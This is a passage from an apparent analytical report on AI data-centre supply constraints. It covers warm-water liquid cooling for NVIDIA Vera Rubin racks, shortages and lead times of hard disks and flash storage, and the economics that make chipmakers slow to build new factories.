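The front of a rack has an area of about 1.3 m², so the air would have to move through all of it at nearly 10 metres per second. Many older data centres supply air through perforated floor tiles. ASHRAE, the American engineering society that publishes temperature guidelines for data centres, reported in *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021) that the best could deliver about 0.9 m³ per second per tile. At that rate, one Vera Rubin rack would need the air from 14 tiles. ASHRAE also found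 that fans in dense servers often used 10–20% of the power. In this rack that would be 23–45 kilowatts, several times what a typical air-cooled rack uses in total.

### What 45°C coolant makes possible

In January 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said at the CES trade show that Rubin could be cooled with 45°C water and that "no water chillers are necessary". Shares in chiller manufacturers fell by as much as 10% within hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026).

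NVIDIA later made a more careful claim, that dry coolers can provide the cooling in many climates, with chillers running for perhaps 1% of the year in some places. According to NVIDIA, a data centre in a favourable climate could cut its cooling water use from 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year to almost nothing, because dry coolers evaporate no water.

*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) models liquid cooling with weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. It estimates how warm the coolant must be for a data centre to do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year. With dry coolers, 45°C would be enough on 77.2% of the world's land, and 49°C would be enough in every climate zone, although Abu Dhabi would need 50°C. With cooling towers, 33°C would be enough in every zone, although Abu Dhabi would need 34°C.

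This supports NVIDIA's claim for most places but makes Rubin look less revolutionary. Haddon reports in *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?* that Joe Capes, chief executive of the cooling company LiquidStack, said Blackwell already accepted water at up to 40°C. In Zhang and colleagues' model, 40°C would cover 71.0% of the world's land, so raising the limit to 45°C adds only about six percentage points. Land area is an imperfect guide, since developers choose sites for their power supply and network connections as well as their weather.

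Even at 99.5%, a dry cooler may not be enough during the 44 hottest hours of the year. An operator can reduce the computing load during those hours or install a chiller that rarely runs, which saves electricity, but the operator still has to buy the chiller. Warmer coolant does allow smaller outdoor equipment. Maciek Szadkowski, chief technology officer of the cooling company DCX, told Haddon that raising the limit from 35°C to 45°C could cut spending on that equipment by a third in moderate climates such as northern Virginia's.

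NVIDIA's water figure is also plausible. It works out at about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, within the range of 0.38 to 2.63 litres that Zhang and colleagues' model gives for cooling towers, depending on climate and coolant temperature. At NVIDIA's rate, cooling a Vera Rubin rack at full power would evaporate about 6,100 litres a day. Dry coolers avoid this evaporation, and they used slightly less electricity overall than cooling towers in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature that the group tested. The power a fan draws rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of its full power, while a cooling tower's spray pumps run constantly.

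### What warmer coolant gives up

Warmer coolant removes less heat from a chip because the temperature difference between them is smaller. With a processor die at 105°C, the difference is 75°C for coolant at 30°C and 60°C for coolant at 45°C, so the same cold plate can remove 20% less heat with the warmer coolant. For HBM with a 95°C limit, the reduction is 23%. NVIDIA makes up for this with better cold plates and says Rubin keeps its full performance with 45°C coolant.

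Hotter transistors also waste more power because more current leaks through them when they are switched off. Zhang and colleagues combined their cooling model with measurements of GPU servers to find the coolant temperature that minimized total electricity use. With cooling towers, that temperature was 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, where the air is cool enough that warmer coolant saves little. Above those temperatures, the servers' extra power outweighed the savings on cooling. The measurements came from an earlier generation of GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether Rubin's power stays constant at 45°C. NVIDIA's statement about performance does not establish this, because a chip can run at the same speed while drawing more power.

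When a large job such as training synchronizes work across many chips, the other chips have to wait for the slowest. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) warns that warm cooling water can cause individual chips to throttle, and that the resulting delays often cancel out the energy saved on cooling.

Operators seem to share some of these concerns. Eric Williams of the data-centre developer Compass told Haddon that large cloud customers often choose cooler water for consistency and to reduce risk, and that customers did not yet regularly ask to run data centres hotter. Compass was designing for 80% liquid and 20% air cooling, partly because storage, networking and less dense servers share the same buildings. Most of Haddon's other sources sell cooling equipment, so they have a reason to defend demand for it, but Williams's account concerns what customers order.

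Future hardware is another reason to plan for cooler water. Vertiv describes an agreement among AMD, Intel, Meta, Samsung, NVIDIA and others to treat 30°C as the lowest coolant temperature that new hardware should require. Operators can easily run an existing loop warmer than designed, but making it colder may require more chillers or a different kind. A building that cannot supply coolant below 45°C would suit Rubin but might be unable to cool a later chip. Artman (2025), an engineer at AMD, has already noted interest in coolant below 30°C for the densest AI hardware.

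### Liquid and air on the same GPU

Latif, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *Cooling Matters*, compared two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by liquid and the other by air. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 32 billion weights and trained three smaller models on video. They also ran a two-hour stress test that kept all the GPUs at full load.

| | Liquid-cooled | Air-cooled |
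|---|---|---|
| Average server power in training | 5.2 kW | 6.2 kW |
| Server power in the stress test | 7.0 kW | 8.2 kW |
| GPU temperature in the stress test | 41–50°C | 54–72°C |
| Speed per GPU in the stress test | 54 teraFLOPS | 46 teraFLOPS |

The liquid-cooled server used about 16% less power in training but finished only 1.34% sooner on average. Most of that gain came from two of the video models, which finished 3% and 5% sooner. The average gain for the other six models was less than 0.5%. The GPUs were only about 60% busy on the two video models, so something other than the GPUs was probably slowing the work. The servers also had different CPUs, which could explain the gains on those two models.

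The GPUs accounted for only about 150 watts of the one-kilowatt saving. Their power draw fell by about 4%, which is consistent with less leakage at lower temperatures. Latif and colleagues attribute most of the rest to fans, because the air-cooled server had eight and the liquid-cooled one had four. But the liquid-cooled server also drew 0.4 kilowatts less when idle, when fans use little power, so its CPU may account for some of the saving. Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment.

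The speed difference was larger in the stress test, at 17%, probably because the air-cooled GPUs had to lower their clock speeds. In training, those GPUs averaged about two-thirds of their rated power or less on most models, which air cooling could handle. The training result therefore shows that liquid cooling does little for the speed of GPUs that air can already keep cool.

The experiment cannot show the benefit of liquid cooling for a Vera Rubin rack, which has no air-cooled version to compare with. Without liquid cooling, operators would have to spread the same GPUs over many more racks, with longer connections between them, or run them at much lower power. The experiment also used chilled water at 20°C, so it did not test warm coolant, and it measured single servers rather than a whole building.

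Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of a data centre's efficiency, can get worse even when the data centre uses less electricity. PUE is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses, and SemiAnalysis points out that server fans generally count as computing equipment. If each of Latif and colleagues' servers needed another kilowatt for cooling and power losses in the building, the air-cooled server would have a PUE of 7.2 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 1.16. The liquid-cooled server would have a worse PUE of 6.2 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 1.19, despite using less electricity in total.

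Ko and colleagues calculate that warm-water cooling would lower a modelled mid-sized data centre's PUE from 1.43 to 1.25 and its total electricity use by 37.9%. The lower PUE explains a reduction of only about 13%, so the computing equipment would also have to use about 29% less power, nearly twice the saving in Latif and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues' estimate is easier to interpret because it covers only cooling energy, which they expect liquid cooling to reduce by 25–56% at typical temperatures.

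### Hotter packages, stacked memory and leaks

The larger packages that TSMC plans for 2028 could well produce more than 3 kilowatts. Engineers describe the task with thermal resistance, the difference in temperature between chip and coolant divided by the power. To keep a 2,300-watt package like Rubin's below 105°C with 45°C coolant, the resistance must be no more than

60 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 0.026°C per watt

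A 3,500-watt package with the same thermal resistance would be 91°C hotter than its coolant, so the coolant would have to enter at 14°C. Coolant that cold would require chillers in most climates, and moisture from humid air could condense on the pipes.

However, thermal resistance falls as the area grows. If the extra 1,200 watts came from additional dies of the same kind, the heat flux would not change, and a larger cold plate with about 50% more coolant could keep the chip at the same temperature. Cooling is harder when power rises but the area stays the same. Laboratory designs far exceed current needs. Zhang and colleagues cite one that removed 3,000 watts per cm², more than 20 times the upper estimate for Rubin, while using less than one watt per cm² for pumping. Making such fine channels cheaply and keeping them clean for years are separate challenges.

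Heat is also uneven across a chip. Suppose the coolant is at 45°C and an average spot on the die is 40°C hotter, at 85°C. If no heat spread sideways, a spot producing 50% more heat would be about 60°C hotter than the coolant. It would reach about 105°C and make the GPU throttle, even though the chip's average temperature would be well below the throttling limit.

Vertiv notes that the parts of a package also differ in height, which makes it harder for one flat cold plate to press firmly on all of them. Heat from the lowest dies in an HBM stack has to pass through all the dies above before it reaches the plate. Stacking memory and a processor directly together would be harder still, because the processor's heat would have to pass through any memory above it, which has a lower temperature limit, while memory below would sit between the processor and its power supply.

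Racks are also producing more heat, and Zhang and colleagues report that projections of 500 to 600 kilowatts per rack are increasingly common. If the coolant warms by 10°C as it passes through, a 600-kilowatt rack would need more than 15 kg of it per second. That would require larger pipes and pumps but no new physics.

Leaks are a more ordinary problem. A Vera Rubin rack has 27 trays, so it has 54 coolant connections if each tray has one inlet and one outlet. If one in 10,000 connections leaked each year, a rate made up for illustration, a site with 1,000 racks would have five or six leaks a year. NVIDIA's water-based coolant can damage electronics, so operators need sensors and valves that can shut off a leaking section quickly. They also install spare pumps because a failed coolant distribution unit can stop several racks at once.

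Experience suggests that these risks are manageable. Google has used liquid cooling since 2018 and says its latest distribution unit design allows 99.999% uptime, according to Converge Digest. That is about five minutes of downtime a year. Immersion cooling, which submerges whole servers in a non-conducting fluid, would make leaks less dangerous to the electronics, but Ko and colleagues describe it as costly and hard to fit into existing halls. Cold plates have become the standard for dense AI racks.

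### Fitting liquid cooling into older buildings

Ko and colleagues put the power of a traditional air-cooled rack at 7 to 10 kilowatts. A hall built for 100 racks of 10 kilowatts each has about one megawatt of power and cooling, enough for only four Vera Rubin racks, which would leave most of the floor empty. Arthur Hu, an executive at Lenovo, says in an article reposted on longform.social that companies usually put hot-water cooling in new buildings because a corner of an old one would not have enough power.

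Most older sites also lack the distribution units, dry coolers and water pipes that 45°C cooling needs, according to Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories*. Iceotope sells a system that needs neither distribution units nor building water, so it benefits from this argument. But ASHRAE also reported in 2021 that older halls have trouble with dense equipment. Many operators replacing old servers were already leaving racks partly empty to stay within the building's limits.

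Supermicro offers two intermediate options. A rear-door heat exchanger is a water-filled radiator on the back of a rack that cools the air as it leaves. It works with ordinary fan-cooled servers but needs a water supply. A liquid-to-air sidecar is a cabinet beside the rack that takes heat from the coolant and blows it into the room, so it needs no building water. The building's air conditioning must then remove that heat, so a sidecar for a full Vera Rubin rack would run into the same airflow problem as fans. A sidecar makes more sense for a few smaller servers, such as Supermicro's eight-GPU Rubin system.

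Some heat reaches the room even with cold plates. Supermicro says its cooling for that smaller system captures more than 98% of the heat, while Ko and colleagues' example assumes 95%. At 227 kilowatts, the remaining 2–5% would be 5 to 11 kilowatts, about as much as an ordinary air-cooled rack produces. A hall of liquid-cooled racks may therefore still need some air conditioning.

### Can manufacturers supply enough cooling equipment?

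At NVIDIA's December 2026 rate of 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, data centres need about 227 megawatts of new cooling capacity every month to run the racks at full power. This would take about 230 of the one-megawatt cooling towers in Supermicro's design. Each month's racks also need 54,000 tray connections, at two per tray.

Lead times for chillers and distribution units are hard to establish from manufacturers' statements, which mainly cover orders and stock. On 30 October 2026, Trane Technologies (2026), a large manufacturer of chillers, reported a backlog of $12.5 billion, up 73% in a year. At its third-quarter sales rate of $6.8 billion, the company would take about five and a half months to fill those orders. That is an average for all its products, including home air conditioning and refrigerated transport, and the wait for a large chiller could be much longer. Customers also order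 some equipment long before they need it.

Trane's production is growing as well. Revenue rose by 18% in a year, and new orders in the quarter were only 7% higher than sales. In the Americas, the backlog for commercial buildings had grown by about 80%, but orders for the whole division exceeded sales by only 1%, so the large backlog there had almost stopped growing. Trane's shares also fell after Huang's remark about chillers, but its orders in the third quarter were about a fifth higher than a year earlier.

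Makers of smaller parts are trying to keep ahead of demand. In November, an engineer at Danfoss, which makes hoses and couplings, said the company orders more material than its customers forecast and works with distributors that keep a minimum stock. *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts* (Stevens, 2026), which reports these remarks, also describes frequent rush orders. The distributors' stock shortens delays because they can assemble a hose to order from parts they already have. Google's plan to publish its distribution-unit design, which Converge Digest also reports, could allow more manufacturers to make compatible units.

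Production of cooling equipment is also easier to expand than chip production because several companies make each main component, and a cooling factory needs no EUV machines or cleanrooms like TSMC's. Operators can substitute one kind of outdoor cooler for another if their site allows it. They have less choice inside the rack, where cold plates must fit a particular board and NVIDIA has to approve the parts.

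There seems to be no public record of an AI data centre opening late because of cooling equipment alone. This is only weak evidence that cooling supply is not a problem, since developers rarely explain delays in that much detail and a late power connection can hide late chillers. It does, however, agree with the view TSMC's chief executive gave in January 2026. NVIDIA's shipments since then show that manufacturers can supply cold plates and tray connections in large numbers, but not how many of the racks went straight into a building that was ready to cool them.

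## High-capacity storage and its lead times

Hard disks hold most of the data that a data centre's accelerators read and write. High-capacity disks have been scarce since 2025, and by October 2026 the largest manufacturers had promised much of their output years ahead. The shortage has made storage more expensive, but disks are a small part of the cost of an AI cluster, and operators have several ways to manage with fewer of them.

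### What AI systems store

TrendForce's *Soaring Inference AI Demand Triggers Severe Nearline HDD Shortages* (2025) divides stored data into hot, warm and cold by how often programs access it. Data centres usually keep hot and warm data on flash and cold data on disk.

| Data | How programs use it | Suitable storage |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | read during a run, then kept for the next one | flash during the run, disk afterwards |
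| Recent checkpoints | written often, read after a failure | flash |
| Old checkpoints and logs | rarely read | disk or tape |
| Generated images and video | read often at first, then rarely | flash, then disk |
| KV caches of paused conversations | read when the user returns | CPU memory or flash |

Text takes up little space. At about 4 bytes per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train LLaMA-3 70B come to 60 TB, which fits on two 30 TB disks. Ten million hours of video at 2 GB an hour would fill 667 such disks.

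A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training, so that the operator can restart from that point after a failure. Suppose a checkpoint of LLaMA-3 70B stores 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the software uses to adjust the weight. Its size is then

70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB

The table shows how long this takes to write at 0.3 GB/s per hard disk and 3 GB/s per flash drive. The last column assumes that the operator saves a checkpoint after every hour of training and that the GPUs wait for the write to finish.

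| Storage | Write time | Share of total time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hard disk | 54 minutes | 48% |
| 100 hard disks | 33 seconds | 0.9% |
| 1 flash drive | 5.4 minutes | 8% |
| 50 flash drives | 6.5 seconds | 0.2% |

Software can shorten the wait by first copying the checkpoint to the CPUs' memory, then writing it to storage while training continues. Disks are more useful for keeping checkpoints afterwards. A 90-day run with hourly checkpoints produces 2,160 of them, or about 2,100 TB, which fills 71 disks. A model with a trillion weights would need about 1,000 disks.

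According to an article quoted in dshr's blog post *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), companies keep old checkpoints and training records so they can retrain models, provide evidence to regulators and go back to an earlier version if a model starts to misbehave.

### How the shortage developed

In September 2025, TrendForce reported that lead times for nearline disks had grown from a few weeks to more than 52 weeks. In October, Seagate's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) described the company's nearline production as largely committed through 2026. A month later, Han and Chen's *HDD delivery delays extend to 2 years* reported waits of more than two years.

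Western Digital, the other large manufacturer, had sold all its 2026 production by February, most of it to seven customers (Maruccia, 2026, *Western Digital's HDD production for 2026 is already sold out*). By June the shortage had spread to small disks for PCs. *HDD供應吃緊加劇 2Q26大宗貿易價季增10%、雲端巨頭也缺貨* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that bulk prices for PC disks had risen by about 10% in a quarter and that distributors could hardly find 1 TB and 2 TB models.

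On 27 October 2026, Seagate said that customers had reserved most of its nearline capacity for 2028 and that some agreements ran to 2030, according to iXBT's *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год*.

Supply grew throughout this period. Western Digital shipped 248 exabytes (248 million terabytes) in the quarter to 2 October 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Western Digital увеличила квартальную выручку и прибыль в полтора раза*. Seagate shipped 220 exabytes. Toshiba, the only other manufacturer, has about 10% of the market by capacity, so the world total is about 520 exabytes a quarter.

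Investor research that appeared in 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026) estimates that demand for nearline disks is growing by 40–50% a year and supply by 30–35%, leaving a shortfall of about 300 exabytes in 2026. That would be about a seventh of a year's output at the latest rate. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe how many disks customers would have bought if more had been available.

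### Bookings and lead times

When a disk manufacturer's capacity is allocated until 2028, a buyer's lead time depends on how much supply it has reserved. A cloud company with a supply agreement receives disks every quarter, and its orders may arrive on schedule. The two-year wait applies to buyers that have no agreement or need more than they reserved.

Such a buyer can sometimes get disks sooner by paying more. Seagate said in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in July that factories sometimes produce more than planned, and that customers usually pay more than the contract price for the extra disks. By October, customers had booked all of this extra output too, according to 华尔街见闻's report on that month's call.

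Part of the reported rise in lead times also reflects a change in how manufacturers sell. Seagate secures orders before it starts making the drives, and production takes three to four quarters, starting with the wafers for the recording heads. A customer whose drives are built to order would therefore wait 39 to 52 weeks even if the factory had spare capacity. Lead times of a few weeks are possible only when finished or partly finished drives are in stock.

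Allocations made years ahead are also less definite than orders. In October, Seagate had agreed on prices and drive models for 2027 but was still negotiating them for 2028. Western Digital's seven largest customers had shared their expected needs into 2031, but the company's finance chief said agreements cover less of the volume in later years and even less of the pricing. Asianet Newsable's *WDC Slides Overnight Post-Earnings Despite Goldman’s Upside Call* reports these remarks.

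### More data on each disk

A hard disk contains a stack of spinning platters, with a recording head for each side of each platter. Its capacity is

number of platters × terabytes per platter

Seagate's largest drives have ten platters and 20 heads. Increasing the capacity of each platter from 3 TB to 4.4 TB raises a drive's capacity from 30 TB to 44 TB, so the same number of drives can hold 47% more data. Each drive still needs one motor, one case and one set of electronics, and takes up one server slot.

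To fit more data on a platter, engineers have to make each magnetic spot smaller. Very small spots can lose their magnetic direction at ordinary temperatures unless the platter's material strongly resists change. However, a head has trouble writing to such material. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this with a tiny laser in each head. The laser heats a spot for about a nanosecond while the head magnetizes it, and the spot then cools and keeps its direction.

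Seagate took 23 years to go from a demonstration of HAMR to the start of deployment, dshr notes. By June 2026, HAMR drives made up about 40% of the nearline capacity Seagate shipped, and the company expects that share to reach half by the end of the year.

| Drive | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate Mozaic 3 (HAMR) | 30 TB and above | all major cloud customers use it |
| Seagate Mozaic 4 (HAMR) | up to 44 TB | production growing, for two large cloud companies |
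| Seagate Mozaic 5 (HAMR) | 50 TB and above | customer tests from late 2027 |
| Western Digital, without HAMR | up to 40 TB | in volume production since the June quarter |
| Western Digital HAMR | 44 TB | volume shipments from the first half of 2027 |
| Toshiba M12 (microwave-assisted) | over 30 TB | due in 2027 |

Western Digital also gets about 20% more capacity by overlapping the tracks on a platter like roof tiles, according to MarketBeat's *Western Digital Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Rewriting one track damages the adjacent track, which makes old data harder to change, so customers have to adapt their software.

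By Seagate's own figures, extra platters seem to have contributed about as much to its growth in fiscal 2026 as higher density, which the company presents as the main source. The number of drives stayed flat while the number of platters and heads rose by 15–20%, because Seagate made more full-size drives and fewer small ones. In the June quarter, it shipped 34% more capacity than a year earlier, so extra platters explain roughly half of the increase. Growth from extra platters will run out as more of Seagate's drives reach ten platters.

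Each new generation also slows production at first, because Seagate has to pause its lines to change over, more parts fail, and platters and heads spend longer in the machines. The company expects its nearline capacity to grow by about 25% a year. Its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said density gains alone would probably not meet demand in 2029.

#### Testing by customers

Cloud companies qualify a new drive model, meaning they test it in their own systems, before they buy it in volume. In October 2025, Blocks and Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives* (2025) reported that five of the largest cloud customers had qualified Mozaic 3 and that the rest should finish by mid-2026, which they did. A second cloud company was then qualifying Mozaic 4. A year later, production was growing for those two customers.

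In July, Seagate said it had deliberately slowed the introduction of Mozaic 4 while other customers finished testing it. A factory that can make 44 TB drives may therefore have to keep making smaller ones for a while.

#### Heads, platters and other parts

Seagate and Western Digital make their own heads and platters, so they can decide how quickly to expand production of both. They still depend on outside suppliers for smaller parts. According to TechRadar's *Hard drives were supposed to lose the storage war*, Japan's Nitto Denko makes more than 90% of the world's supply of one component of the assemblies that hold the heads. It plans to raise capacity by 40% between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2028, or about 12% a year.

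If every manufacturer used 15–20% more heads each year, as Seagate recently did, they would need 52–73% more of these parts over the same three years. Nitto Denko may have spare capacity, and the growth in heads should slow as drives reach their full number of platters, but this component could still become a bottleneck.

Purchased parts have already become more expensive. Seagate's cost per terabyte used to fall by about 15% a year, but by October 2026 the decline had slowed to around 5%, and the company was adding the extra cost to its prices in new contracts.

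Toshiba is the only manufacturer increasing the number of drives it makes. It has spent about $380 million on a factory in the Philippines to double its nearline capacity between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity amid devastating shortages*. Because Toshiba has about 10% of the market, doubling its capacity would add roughly a tenth to world supply. Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, argues that rivals that make fewer of their own parts will struggle to grow as fast. Tan is a competitor, but the risk is real for Toshiba, which relies more on outside suppliers for heads and platters.

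### Could flash replace hard disks?

The most likely substitute is QLC flash, which stores four bits in each memory cell. It costs less per terabyte than flash with fewer bits per cell, but it is slower to write and wears out sooner. By March 2026, manufacturers were moving towards QLC drives of 122 TB and 245 TB, according to Evertiq's *AI server build-outs drive NAND revenue up 23.8% in 4Q25* (2026).

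Flash storage can access a piece of data in about a tenth of a millisecond, while a hard disk usually takes several milliseconds to move its head and wait for the platter to turn. Larger disks also take longer to read in full, because capacity is growing faster than reading speed. At 0.3 GB/s, reading a 30 TB disk from end to end takes 28 hours, and a 44 TB disk takes 41 hours.

TrendForce says QLC drives use about 30% less power than nearline disks. This is plausible for the largest drives, since a 122 TB flash drive drawing 25 watts uses 0.2 watts per terabyte and a 30 TB disk drawing 9 watts uses 0.3. But dshr describes a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon in which flash racks in Microsoft's data centres caused about four times as many operational emissions per terabyte as disk racks. Those flash racks probably held smaller and faster drives, so the result may not apply to QLC drives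 designed for cold data.

Drive wear hardly matters for data that a program writes once and keeps. Suppose a 122 TB QLC drive can be filled 1,500 times. If a training run spread a 14 TB checkpoint across ten such drives every hour, they would last about 15 years. One such drive that received four 39 GB KV caches every minute would take in 225 TB a day and wear out in just over two years.

Dividing revenue by capacity shipped gives an average price of about $18 per terabyte for Western Digital and $19 for Seagate. The Seagate figure uses its latest quarterly revenue of $4.23 billion, reported in dpa-AFX's *Seagate Q1 Profit Climbs On Higher Revenue; Lifts Dividend* (2026). These averages include consumer disks and older contracts, so a new buyer would pay more. Western Digital's price per terabyte rose by 28% in a year.

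TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* gives a November 2026 spot price of $24.90 for a one-terabit flash chip, or about $195 per terabyte. That is more than ten times the price per terabyte of a finished disk, before adding the flash drive's other parts and the manufacturer's profit. Several reports put finished flash drives at about 20 times the price of disks, or roughly $370 per terabyte. Western Digital put the ratio at six in early 2025.

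At these prices, storing an exabyte costs about $19 million on disk and $370 million on flash. By TrendForce's figure, flash would save about 90 kilowatts, or roughly $160,000 a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Research in 虎嗅网 suggests that customers switch to flash when it costs two to three times as much as disk. It now costs about 20 times as much, so its price would have to fall by 85% to reach three times that of disk, assuming disk prices stayed the same.

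#### Flash is also scarce

TrendForce found that customers who could not get hard disks ordered flash instead in the last quarter of 2025, which tightened flash supply. It then expected flash prices to rise by 85–90% in one quarter. By November 2025, some manufacturers had sold all their QLC flash capacity for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hard drives on backorder for two years*.

Forecasts for the flash market in 2027 differ. Counterpoint expects flash to stay scarce all year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：长期协议已锁定 NAND 厂商 2027-2028 年过半产能* reports that several manufacturers have committed more than half of their 2027 and 2028 capacity and that nearly all the newly announced factories will open in 2029 or later. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and every kind of flash to get cheaper from the second quarter.

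Consumer flash is already getting cheaper, mainly because phone and PC sales have fallen. This will not help data centres much at first, since 20–30% of the world's flash capacity is on older production lines that are poorly suited to data-centre drives. Tom's Hardware's *SSDs, laptops, and phones may get cheaper* reports that Bank of America expects contract prices for data-centre flash to hold roughly steady in early 2027.

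#### Saving KV caches

Saved KV caches are a new source of demand for both flash drives and hard disks. A coding agent's typical context of 119,000 tokens takes up 39 GB as a KV cache in LLaMA-3 70B, but only about half a megabyte as text, so an operator can keep just the text and recompute the cache when the user returns. Recomputing it would take a Rubin GPU about 5 seconds at peak speed, mostly for attention with 16-bit numbers. Two or three flash drives reading in parallel at 4 GB/s each would load a saved cache faster, but it would take about 26 hard disks to match the GPU.

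Loading the cache leaves the GPU free for other work, even when it is no faster than recomputing. If a GPU costs $5 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, recomputing the cache costs about 1.4 cents. If the drives last five years, keeping the cache costs about 0.8 cents a day on flash and 0.04 cents on disk, ignoring electricity and servers. Flash would pay for itself if the user came back within about two days, and disk if the user came back within a month. Many users never return to a conversation, which shortens both periods. Newer models with smaller caches shorten them too.

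Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all say that KV caches are increasing orders for flash drives. Seagate published a paper with SK Hynix that recommends spreading the caches over memory, flash and disk, but Seagate's Mosley said in July that using disks this way was at a very early stage. Western Digital has sent customers samples of faster disks for the same purpose but has not yet set their price.

### Deletion, compression and tape

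Operators can also store less. In the 90-day training run, keeping the last 48 hourly checkpoints and one from each earlier day would leave 136 of the 2,160, a reduction of 94%. Keeping only the 16-bit weights in the daily copies would shrink them to a seventh of their size, but training could not resume from them exactly where it stopped.

Compression can make text and logs several times smaller, but it barely shrinks photographs and video, which are usually compressed already. Companies may also be reluctant to delete data that could later be useful for training.

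Tape suits data that nobody expects to need soon, because a robot must fetch and load a cartridge before a program can read the data. The three companies behind the main tape format shipped 176.5 exabytes in 2024, up 15% in a year, according to dshr. Western Digital shipped more than that on disks in one quarter of 2026, so tape could not quickly replace a large share of disks.

### Has storage held back AI computing?

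Disks cost little compared with processors. Western Digital and Seagate together took in $8.6 billion in the latest quarter, about 7% of the $115.8 billion that NVIDIA took in over nearly the same period. The disks used for AI cost even less than that, because many went to other uses, such as storing video for ordinary cloud services.

If a data centre keeps 5,000 TB on disk for each Vera Rubin rack, the disks cost $95,000 at $19 per terabyte. That is about 1% of the $9.1 million that Bernstein estimates a rack could cost in 2027. The servers that hold the disks would add to this, but doubling the price of the disks would raise the total by only about 1%.

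A shortage of inexpensive disks could still idle expensive machines if no disks were available at any price, but an operator facing a two-year wait could buy flash instead. Replacing all 5,000 TB would cost about $1.8 million extra. A rack that lasts four years loses about $190,000 of its value each month, so the extra cost would be less than that of leaving the rack idle for ten months. Most operators would need to replace only part of their disks, and could delete some data or move it to tape.

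The amount of storage needed per GPU also varies, whereas every Rubin GPU has eight HBM stacks. When an analyst asked in July how many disks each GPU rack needs, Mosley said it depends on the application and "could be a lot, it could be a little".

Evidence from the server market points to bottlenecks other than disks. In April 2026, TrendForce cut its forecast for growth in server shipments from nearly 20% to 13%. It blamed long lead times for circuit boards, CPUs, power-management chips and the controllers that monitor servers, according to Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026). It did not name disks. The evidence is only indirect, because a company could receive its servers on time and still wait for storage.

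Small buyers are more exposed to storage shortages than large cloud companies. IT Brew's *What an IT pro can do during the storage supply apocalypse* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC saying that suppliers serve the largest cloud companies first. It also quotes an executive at the storage software company MinIO, who said that customers rushing to finish AI projects were worried about getting enough storage and advised them to reuse old hardware. These projects probably account for a small share of the world's AI computing, most of which belongs to companies with supply agreements.

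Cloud companies in China have cut their 2027 orders for flash drives, partly because they cannot get enough GPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK Stock Falls Overnight*. They also have too many drives in stock.

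## Why suppliers expand slowly

When chipmakers decide whether to build a factory, they fear reversals in demand like Chinese cloud companies' cuts to their flash orders. A factory costs billions of dollars, takes years to open and may need a decade of sales to pay for itself. By the time it opens, the shortage that justified it may be over. High prices therefore increase supply only after a long delay, and sometimes by too much.

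### Building too much or too little

Suppose a chipmaker is considering another factory, which would cost $20 billion and open in three years. (All figures here are invented.) If demand stays strong, the factory will earn $6.5 billion a year after running costs for ten years, or $65 billion in total. Because the company could invest its money elsewhere at a return of 10% a year, those future earnings are worth only about $30 billion today, a gain of $10 billion over the cost of the factory. If demand falls before the factory opens, it will earn only a tenth as much, worth about $3 billion today, and the company will lose $17 billion.

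Building too little therefore costs the company $10 billion in missed profit, and building too much costs it $17 billion. If p is the probability that demand stays strong, the factory pays on average only when

p > 17 ÷ (10 + 17) ≈ 63%

A company that puts the probability of strong demand at 60% would not build the factory, partly because of the delay before it opens. If the factory could open immediately, its earnings in a strong market would be worth $40 billion, and the threshold would fall to about 45%.

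Suppose customers would make $10 billion of extra profit from the factory's chips if demand stayed strong. They and the chipmaker would then gain $20 billion together, so building would make sense for the group if the probability of strong demand were above 46%. At 60%, the factory is a good investment for the group but a bad one for the chipmaker, which has to pay for it. Customers can make it worthwhile for the chipmaker by paying an $8 billion deposit, which they lose if they don't buy the chips.

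| | Demand stays strong (60%) | Demand falls (40%) | Average for the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | +$10 billion | −$17 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Factory with deposit | +$10 billion | −$9 billion | +$2.4 billion |

The deposit costs the customers $3.2 billion on average, but the factory brings them an average of $6 billion.

### What chipmakers did after earlier booms

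TSMC's spending fits this explanation. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company invested $167 billion in the five years to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three. It therefore averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, and then spent about $30 billion in each of the next two years. As Chiam and colleagues point out, spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* attributes the current chip shortage to those flat years. The timing is right, since a factory takes two to three years to build. Wei said in January that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's.

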